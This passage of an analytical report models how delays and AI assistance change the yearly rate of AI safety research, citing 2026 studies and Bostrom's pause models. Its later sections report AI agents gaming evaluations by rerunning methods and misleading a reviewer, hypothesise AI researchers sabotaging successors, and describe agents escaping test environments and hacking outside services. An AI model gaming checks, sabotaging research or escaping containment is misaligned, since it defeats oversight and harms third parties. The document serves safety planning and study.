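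AI's effect on the slow replacement of one generation's ideas by the next is less clear. Developers release new models every few months, so a field staffed by AIs wouldn't have to wait for anyone to retire. But successive models learn from much of the same human writing, and may inherit the concepts that a new generation is supposed to question. Developers could try to train models that think in more varied ways, which Trammell expects to become possible eventually.

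People may also want to understand a safety argument before they rely on it. If AI systems complete 25 years of theory in a few months and human experts then need two years to check it, the whole process takes at least two years.

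## Adding the work done by AI systems

AI systems already do some safety research, so a headcount no longer captures all the effort in the field. To include their work in the yearly rate, a delay model needs estimates of how much human research that work replaces and which parts of safety research it speeds up. Most measurements so far come from AI research in general, and only a few from safety.

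### Agents that train away known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured safety work directly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In this 2026 experiment, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, each team of AI agents tried to correct one bad behaviour in a small language model. The ten behaviours included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

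Each team had up to 48 hours and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

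On all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and nearly all of them held up when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over, so the researchers' choice of several different tests was important to the result.

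For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. With five agents working at once, that is 32 agent-hours per behaviour, and the researchers also had at most 32 hours per behaviour on average. On these numbers, an hour of an agent's work was worth about an hour of a researcher's and cost $4 instead of $150.

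That comparison favours the agents because they tested about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them. On five of the ten behaviours, the agents' methods also lowered the model's score for following instructions by roughly 10 to 12 points, which was too little for the study's safeguard to catch.

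A further test was closer to what AI companies do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

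### Measurements of AI research in general

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks come mostly from ordinary AI development, such as selecting training data, but also include making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test planned the experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task.

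Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency with which the best models reach an expert's result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but these tasks measure general research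 skills, not progress in safety.

Two estimates cover Anthropic as a whole. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

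Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Controlled experiments are rarer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI help, so the experiment doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

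Surveys are weak evidence about that larger difference. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### From time saved to researcher-equivalents

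Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and people spend the time they save on the rest. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law applied to tasks instead of sequential steps. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes 9.2 times as fast. If AI does only half the work at that speed, research goes twice as fast. As AI gets faster, increasing its share of the work soon matters more than increasing its speed further. Starting from 90% and 100 times, raising the share to 95% makes research 17 times as fast, while raising the speed to 1,000 times makes it only 9.9 times as fast.

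If the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led took no human time, the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.35. METR's estimates suggest that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would require it to take over about 45% of the work. Both figures can be right, since AI also helps with work that people lead. They also measure different things, because a model's benchmark scores can rise quickly even if nobody saved much time.

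The formula leaves out the time people must spend checking what AI produces. If checking takes a fifth of the time people would have needed to do the work themselves, a task that took ten hours now needs two hours of human checking, however fast the AI is. With f = 0.9 and s = 100, the overall speed-up falls from 9.2 to 3.5. Even if AI did all the research instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5.

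A speed-up differs from a larger workforce. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without them. According to the essay, Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to help that much.

Researchers who work S times as fast make progress S times as fast. Hiring S times as many people multiplies progress by only S^a. A *researcher-equivalent* is the amount of human research effort that would produce the same progress as a given amount of AI assistance. If everyone in a field of E researchers works S times as fast, the field makes as much progress as

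E × S^(1/a)

researchers would without AI. A tenfold speed-up is therefore worth a tenfold workforce when a = 1, but a hundredfold workforce when a = 0.5. Extra copies of an AI agent, on the other hand, count as extra researchers and duplicate work as people do.

The starting rate may already include some AI assistance. If someone estimates that safety research lowers risk by 5% a year in 2026, AI has already contributed to that 5%. Multiplying it by the full speed-up from today's AI would count the same help twice, so only further increases in AI assistance should raise the rate.

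### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Treating AI work as a single quantity of labour can also mislead. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. In this model, better efficiency gives more AI labour from the same chips, and better capability widens the range of tasks AI can do.

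The speed-up formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks. In Tadepalli's model, researchers can change the mix, for example by running many more cheap experiments when human insight is scarce. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one can't replace any of the other. Tadepalli's calibration uses 0.61. The table shows the resulting increase in total research capacity, with AI labour measured in researcher-equivalents as a multiple of the human workforce.

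| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed mix, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, AI labour 10 times human | σ = 0.61, AI labour 100 times human | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

Ten times more AI labour adds almost nothing to research capacity when AI can do 25% of the tasks, but raises it about sixfold when AI can do 90%. The largest increases depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.3, unlimited AI labour on 90% of the tasks would raise capacity 27-fold instead of about 370-fold.

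Nobody has estimated σ for safety research. It could be low if the work includes a few judgements that no number of experiments can replace.

### Chips, and how much of the work goes to safety

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Experiments need computing power too, and in 2024 they accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use spending to estimate how much this need limits research. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%.

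One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour also has a weight of one third in safety research, ten times as much labour with the same computing power multiplies effort by only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If AI researchers also chose better experiments and so used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, effort would rise to about 3.8 times its original level. These weights are most reliable for small changes. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, a tenfold rise in labour alone would raise effort even less.

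Evidence from Anthropic suggests that computing power hasn't tightly limited research so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that computing power would hold research back, but thinks computing power could become a limit soon afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

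Half-hour training runs by Chen and colleagues suggest that safety research may need less computing power than building new models. But the researchers expect harder failures to take more computing power to study, because some appear only when an AI agent works for days, and many such runs may be needed to observe them reliably.

The share of AI labour that goes to safety may matter more than the total amount. In Olson's count, safety staff make up about 3.4% of employees at four AI companies. If those companies had AI labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers and put the same share into safety, a field of 600 would gain 340 researcher-equivalents and grow to 940. Growing the field tenfold, to 6,000, would take 5,400 researcher-equivalents, more than half of the AI labour.

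No public figure shows how AI companies divide this labour between safety and making their models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

Buying AI labour directly is cheap by comparison. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, $10 million would buy 2.5 million agent-hours, as many hours as 1,250 people work in a year. How many researcher-equivalents that adds depends on the task. Experiments would cost extra, and someone would still have to choose the problems and check the results.

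### A tenfold rise in effort for one year

Suppose AI assistance raises safety effort tenfold overnight and keeps it there for a year. The starting rate is again 5% after steady growth of 21% a year, so β is 3.8 if a = 1 and 1.9 if a = 0.5. While effort stays constant, safety knowledge after t years is

A(t) = [1 + β × r₀ × m^a × t]^(1/β)

where m is the multiple of today's effort and r₀ is the rate before the rise. With m = 10, a = 1 and t = 1, knowledge reaches 1.32 times its starting level, so the risk falls to 0.76 of what it was. The table gives the risk after one year as a multiple of today's.

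| What changes | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the old 5% rate continues | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten times as many researcher-equivalents | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Ten times as much labour, same computing power | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| The same researchers work ten times as fast | 0.76 | 0.70 |

From a starting risk of 50%, ten times as many researcher-equivalents would lower the risk to 38% with no duplication and to 44% with a lot. At the old rate, those reductions would take about 5.6 and 2.8 years, respectively. Without depletion or duplication, the risk would fall to 30%.

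The third row uses the labour weight of one third, so most of the benefit disappears: a tenfold increase in labour raises effort only 2.2-fold. The last row also needs experiments to run ten times as fast, which better AI researchers can't achieve by themselves. This row gives the best result in the crowded field because faster researchers can still read each other's findings before starting the next step.

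Research also slows during the year. With a = 1, the yearly rate falls from 50% at the start to 17% by the end. A second year at the same effort removes 12% of the remaining risk, compared with 24% in the first year. If AI assistance ended after one year and the field returned to its original size, the rate would drop to 1.7%.

Continued growth in AI labour would have a more lasting effect than a single jump. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If total safety effort grew that fast, the yearly rate would climb from 5% towards 31%, and three years of research would leave 0.61 of today's risk instead of 0.86. The growth rate could be higher if the research done per chip also rose each year, and it would be lower if the field reached the cap on simultaneous work.

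AI labour could keep accelerating without more chips if AI improved itself fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this feedback was still too weak to sustain this, but was getting stronger. Such acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The capabilities driving it would not necessarily speed up safety research equally, because the feedback requires only that AI gets better at improving AI.

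### Research without a reliable score

The largest disagreement is about whether AI's success on tasks with a clear score will extend to work that is hard to check. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can specify it fully, check the result easily and get quick feedback. It also helps if many examples of similar work exist and the task doesn't combine knowledge from many fields. Running a standard set of tests on a new model meets most of these conditions, but defining deception precisely enough to know that a test detects it meets few.

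In March 2026, Africa expected AI to carry out nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected a gain of perhaps twofold in turning vague worries into precise questions, with no sudden improvement within 18 months. The twofold figure is a guess, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence thin. But Africa reports that three of five research agendas lacked the right precise questions, so faster experiments wouldn't have removed their main obstacle.

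METR's judgement tasks support this view. AI models designed new evaluations, and METR staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is close to real safety work, so this failure is more informative than another coding result. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to areas where computers can't easily check the answers.

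TasteVal partly tested this dispute with versions of four tasks that hid from the models how their work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The experts had worked with a visible score, so the comparison may understate the models' relative efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

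Both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so hiding the score didn't clearly slow the improvement from one model to the next. If performance on these tasks also doubles every three months, losing half of it puts AI only about three months behind. This is a good reason not to assume that unscored work will take decades to automate. But each task still had a true score, which the models could partly reconstruct by building their own tests. Researchers working on a new danger may not know what such a test should measure.

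Other results also suggest that AI systems' judgement is improving. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks too. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with an important component that didn't already exist in the literature. This lack of completely new ideas is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the human experts' submissions had no such component either. Most of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, as the better models did. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations, in which case they are a poor test of the rarer work that opens a new field.

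People also disagree about how much hard-to-check work safety needs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about whether people can safely automate alignment research. According to Africa's summary, he thinks independent lines of evidence could make the case for a system's safety reasonably easy to verify. AI could then produce much of that evidence through ordinary experiments. Sceptics suspect that this works only if people can follow the arguments needed to align superintelligence.

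The effect on the yearly rate depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If every safety method needs both, the slower kind limits the overall speed-up. For example, if half the work is easy to check and becomes 100 times as fast, while the other half becomes twice as fast, the overall speed-up is 3.9. If only a tenth of the work is the slower kind, the overall speed-up is 17.

The two kinds of work might instead address separate dangers. Suppose half of today's risk comes from failures that tests can reveal and half from failures that need better concepts. If a = 1 and AI raises effort tenfold on the first half only, a year of research leaves 0.85 of the total risk instead of 0.76. Doubling effort on the second half as well lowers this only to 0.84. In later years, most of the remaining risk would be of the second kind, so the overall yearly rate would fall towards the slower rate for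 that kind.

For now, the evidence justifies assuming a large speed-up for testing and for training away known failures. For work that can't be scored reliably, a factor of about two is a more cautious assumption. AI systems' judgement may improve enough within a year or two to make that factor too low, but a general measure of their research ability can't show whether it has.

### Shared errors

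The AI agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues often settled on similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from an influential earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Across the ten behaviours, teams that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score better. On two behaviours, the agents changed approach when another one worked better.

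When a good test exists, convergence may do little harm beyond duplicating work. Shared errors are more dangerous when AI also does the checking. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, five reviewers will all miss a given flaw about once in 3,000 cases. But if one flaw in ten is in a blind spot they all share, at least 10% of flaws get through, however many copies review the work. A human who catches half of those flaws lowers that minimum to 5%.

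Using different models might help, but only if they make different errors. Africa reports that research at Google DeepMind on debate, in which AI systems argue before a jury of other systems, ran into trouble partly because the jurors judged too similarly. Chen and colleagues relied on Claude models to do the research, monitor the code and conduct the conversational audits. Their other tests came from many outside groups, and some scored answers by fixed rules, so not every result depended on Claude's judgement.

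Undetected errors make the risk seem lower than it is. Suppose people believe research cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year, and follow Bostrom's rule to launch when the risk reaches 19%. If only half of that yearly progress is real, the true risk at launch is more than 30%. More AI labour makes this worse if it produces convincing but wrong results faster than people can find them.

### AI researchers that can't be trusted

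An AI system doing research might also work against its instructions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, agents reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, they disguised training data that copied the format of a test, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as best came from cheating, and only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its behaviour.

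The low rate of successful cheating is reassuring about agents that make little effort to hide it, but it is weaker evidence about a system that pursues a hidden goal. Such a system could do excellent work whenever people can measure the result, while holding back good ideas or adding subtle flaws elsewhere. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate evaluations or report only its most favourable runs. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's mistakes let an AI's errors through.

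If AI systems that do research train their successors, sabotage could make the yearly rate negative. A flaw that one generation hides in the next would raise transition risk even as published test results improved. Claude Sonnet 5 helped train Claude Opus 4.8 in an experiment, which shows that AI can already take part in this kind of work but gives no evidence of sabotage.

People can still use researchers they don't fully trust if they limit what those researchers can do and check their output. For instance, AI agents could search for flaws in existing safety methods, because people can confirm a flaw by reproducing it. Having agents certify that a system has no dangerous flaws is much riskier. If they report none, the system may be safe, or the agents may have missed a flaw or chosen not to report it.

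## Matching the rate to the kind of delay

A fast-growing AI industry gives safety researchers better models to study, better AI assistants and more computing power every year. A delay can cut off some of these gains or add to them, so a yearly rate estimated before the delay may not hold during it.

| Kind of delay | Researchers and funding | Computing power | AI ability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
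| Slower development before advanced AI exists | Grow while people stay concerned | Grows more slowly | Improves more slowly | Near or below the ordinary rate |
| Freeze on new models | May rise or lapse | Training chips become available | Stays at today's level | May jump, then falls |
| Pause between building a capable system and releasing it | Only people with access can study the system | Developer can reassign its chips | Much higher than today | High at first, then falls |
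| Shift of AI labour to safety | Human numbers matter less | Moves to safety | Keeps improving | Rises with AI labour |

### Slower development before advanced AI exists

A slowdown gives human researchers more time, but it also holds back the AI systems that help them. Suppose advanced AI would normally arrive in five years, and total safety effort grows 3.3-fold a year until then, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. In the uncrowded field from the earlier examples (a = 1, β = 3.8 and a starting rate of 5%), the yearly rate reaches 31% by the fifth year, and a risk of 50% falls to 17%.

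Suppose a slowdown halves the pace of AI development, so that advanced AI takes ten years to arrive and effort grows only 1.8-fold a year. The risk would then fall to 14%, whereas applying the 31% rate to the five extra years would give 3.5%. The field would have as much AI help when advanced AI arrives as it would have had without the slowdown, but it would take twice as long to get there. That doubles total researcher-years, which removes only another 17% of the risk.

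If the field depends entirely on people and grows by 21% a year whatever happens to AI, the same slowdown reduces risk slightly more. The field's rate stays at 5%, so the five extra years remove 22% of the risk that would otherwise have remained.

### A freeze on new models

A freeze stops AI assistants from improving, but it also frees the chips that companies would have used to train new models. Suppose those chips triple safety effort at once, and effort then grows by 21% a year. In the uncrowded field, the yearly rate jumps from 5% to 15%, then drops to about 7% within five years. A 50% risk would by then have fallen to 32%, compared with 39% without the extra chips. The tripling is an assumption, since companies might instead sell the computing power to customers.

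AI systems also keep their current weaknesses during a freeze. People may find better ways to use them, but a model that can't design a useful safety evaluation today may still be unable to do so three years later.

A sudden halt can interrupt even safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. In mid-August, much of the work on its newest model, Astra, was still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure environments first, but that work also had to wait for the move. The company's new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power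 as the activity it monitors.

Bostrom also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a freeze, AI may advance explosively once the freeze ends, with more risk than steady development would have carried. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a two-year freeze would end with 11 times as many chips as it began with. The extra risk could outweigh what researchers achieved during the freeze.

### A pause once a capable system exists

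Bostrom's constant-rate model assumes that safety progress is equally fast in every year of waiting. His phased model, the fullest treatment of a late pause, assumes that progress speeds up when artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes available and then slows down. The pause runs from when AGI becomes available until the developer deploys it.

| Part of the pause | Yearly cut in risk | Share of the starting risk left at the end |
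|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| After that | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

(A yearly cut of 70% removes only about 30% of the risk in 0.3 years.)

Bostrom expects early gains because researchers have the right system to study. Before then, nobody knows the final design, so they can only work with weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once the system exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for failures while raising its abilities gradually, add oversight and use its help in their research. They solve the easiest problems first, so progress slows. After about 1.3 years, the lack of easy problems roughly cancels the advantage of having the system. Eventually, only fundamental research or building a different kind of AI remains.

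The recommended pause depends on the risk when the system first becomes available. The two scenarios below differ only in the rate during the five-year period.

| Risk at the start | Pause if the five-year rate is 5% | Pause if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

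The formula from the constant-rate model shows why the scenarios differ at 50%. After 1.3 years, research has brought the risk down to 26%. At a yearly cut of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 32%, so it is already time to launch. At a yearly cut of 10%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. The phased model also discounts future years, which changes the exact figures but not the pattern.

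Changes in ordinary mortality also affect the pause. If weapons or conflict made possible by near-AGI systems doubled the death rate, the 4.1-year pause would shrink to 1.3 years. If medicine instead brought mortality down to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, the recommended pause starting from a 50% risk would be 6.3 years in both scenarios.

Bostrom also considers decision-makers who don't know the starting risk and run a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. At the 5% rate, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. At the 10% rate, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected benefit rises by 3% to 4% in both scenarios, because the tests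 help decision-makers wait when waiting is most useful.

Bostrom assumed these rates of progress rather than deriving them from research effort. But the equation r = c × E^a × A^(−β) gives a very similar schedule if effective effort rises 50-fold when the pause begins and then stays constant, so that only depletion slows progress. In the uncrowded field, 70% of the risk would remain after 0.3 years, 51% after 1.3 years and 34% after 6.3 years.

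This match implies that if depletion is that strong, someone who accepts Bostrom's rates must believe that access to the system, and help from it, will make safety research about 50 times as productive as it is today. It doesn't show that the rates are right. If the increase were only tenfold, the first 1.3 years would remove 28% of the risk instead of 48%. The increase could be smaller still if the developer let only a few of its own staff study the system.

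A developer that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead over competitors lasts. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, but he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead. At his initial rate, a three-month pause would remove 26% of the risk, so even a short lead could be valuable.

### A shift of AI labour to safety

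Companies could also let AI keep improving while moving more of their automated researchers to safety. This might prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) analyses such an explosion with the same growth equation, applied to AI capability instead of safety knowledge. Under full automation, the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to capability. As in Ord's version, growth then keeps accelerating if a is greater than β.

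Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated what share of labour would have to leave capabilities research to stop that acceleration. Using central values of a = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, they found that the share must rise as AI improves. The table gives the number of researchers as a multiple of today's automated workforce.

| AI capability, relative to today | Share moved to safety | Left on capabilities | Working on safety |
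|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 47% | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 times | 72% | 28 | 72 |
| 1,000 times | 85% | 146 | 854 |

The number of capabilities researchers still grows, but only fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of their work. Capability then grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate rather than a rising one. If companies moved labour out of capabilities research any faster, capability would grow more slowly than exponentially.

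Moving a constant share of the workforce to safety only postpones runaway growth. For example, if capability at first doubles every 4.5 months and no one is moved, capability in the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months. Moving half the workforce would extend this to 44 months, and moving 90% would extend it to about 35 years, which could be long enough for most purposes of a delay.

The required shares are quite uncertain because they depend on a/β, for which Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. At ten times today's capability, the share needed to stop runaway growth is 32% if a/β is 1.2 and 66% if it is 1.9. At a thousand times today's capability, those shares rise to 68% and 96%.

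Research steps that take a fixed time have a similar effect in the model. If better AI can join the research workforce only after a three-month deployment delay, capability never reaches infinity in finite time. But it still grows faster than exponentially, so fixed-time steps alone may leave safety researchers little time.

Stopping runaway growth also doesn't guarantee that safety keeps up. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows exponentially and oversight falls ever further behind, even though almost the whole workforce eventually moves to oversight. Oversight problems get harder so quickly that oversight improves only half as fast as capability. In the uncrowded safety field, knowledge would eventually grow about a quarter as fast as effort. If capability and safety effort both doubled every 4.5 months, the yearly rate would approach 49%, but only if the system awaiting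 launch didn't become more dangerous as its capability grew.

Governments would need a way to enforce the shift. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and supporting safety research with computing power, tax incentives and prizes. They also warn that a government could misuse poorly designed controls to slow every company except one it favoured. Enforcement would be hardest late in the process, when a company could gain most by secretly moving researchers back to capabilities research.

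### What OpenAI did with its pause

The best recent example of a real pause is from September 20 to October 1, 2026, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An agent in a test environment had used a gap in the network filters to reach an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

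OpenAI used the pause mainly to improve security. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that separates a program from the rest of a computer). They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

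On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. *Beijing Business Today* reported that OpenAI would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training.

Better containment makes a model less likely to do harm during training, but it doesn't show that a future superintelligence would have the right goals. It does let researchers study dangerous systems more safely, which is one of the conditions for the early gains in Bostrom's model. Nobody has measured how much the pause lowered transition risk. Eleven days of progress at 5% a year would remove about 0.15% of the remaining risk, and even at 70% a year would remove only 3.6%.

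### Whether effort follows a delay

Some evidence suggests that pauses lead companies to put more effort into safety. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety when it held back frontier training in August. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from test environments, and that in response the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training.

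Those engineers equal a quarter of the 604 technical workers in McAleese's count. If each did as much for safety as an experienced researcher, a yearly rate of 5% would rise to about 6.2%. If each did half as much, it would rise to 5.6%. The true increase is probably smaller, because reliability work often has little to do with catastrophic risk. Both companies were also responding to alarming incidents, which may be why people moved. If so, a delay without such an incident would attract fewer people.

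Safety research effort could also fall. Bostrom suggests that people might see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to pause later, or that paperwork might crowd out useful research. A campaign for a pause could lead AI companies to play down the risk and give safety researchers less money and influence. But even a failed campaign might increase safety funding, if politicians and donors find funding more acceptable than a pause. A long freeze could reduce AI companies' revenue, which pays for much of their safety work.

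Losing researchers could change the best length of delay much more than gaining them in the same proportion. In the earlier example of a field of 600 people, halving the workforce shortens the best delay by more than seven years, while doubling it adds about ten months. A government planning a long delay should therefore secure funding for researchers before the delay begins.

Competition makes it harder to keep up the effort voluntarily. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to pause again and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI later said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage. It proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before they build systems beyond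 agreed limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

Such a rule would give companies a commercial reason to fund safety research during a delay, because success would let them continue sooner. It could also tempt them to produce evidence that passes the check without making their systems much safer. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't decided where to set the limit or how a developer would pass.

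### Waiting early or late

Bostrom's phased model supports the objection that if AI development slows now, safety researchers will spend the extra time on systems that may be poor substitutes for AGI. An extra year of waiting removes 5% of the risk at the assumed pre-AGI rate, while the first 1.3 years with the actual system remove 48%.

When Bostrom allows the date of AGI to change as well as the length of the pause, the best choice is often to reach AGI sooner. Suppose the risk is 50% today, AGI would normally arrive in five years, and research cuts risk by 5% a year until then. In the model, it is best to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 20% if the same pause followed AGI arriving on schedule. But about 12% of people now alive would die during the five-year wait.

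The choice depends on the background hazard. At ordinary mortality rates, a person alive today has a 72% chance of living until the earlier launch and surviving it, compared with 68% for the later one. With Binder's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival is 74% with the earlier launch and 79% with the later one. So better research subjects don't settle the question for someone who mainly cares about humanity's survival. An early slowdown also doesn't prevent a late pause, unless it uses up the public's willingness to wait.

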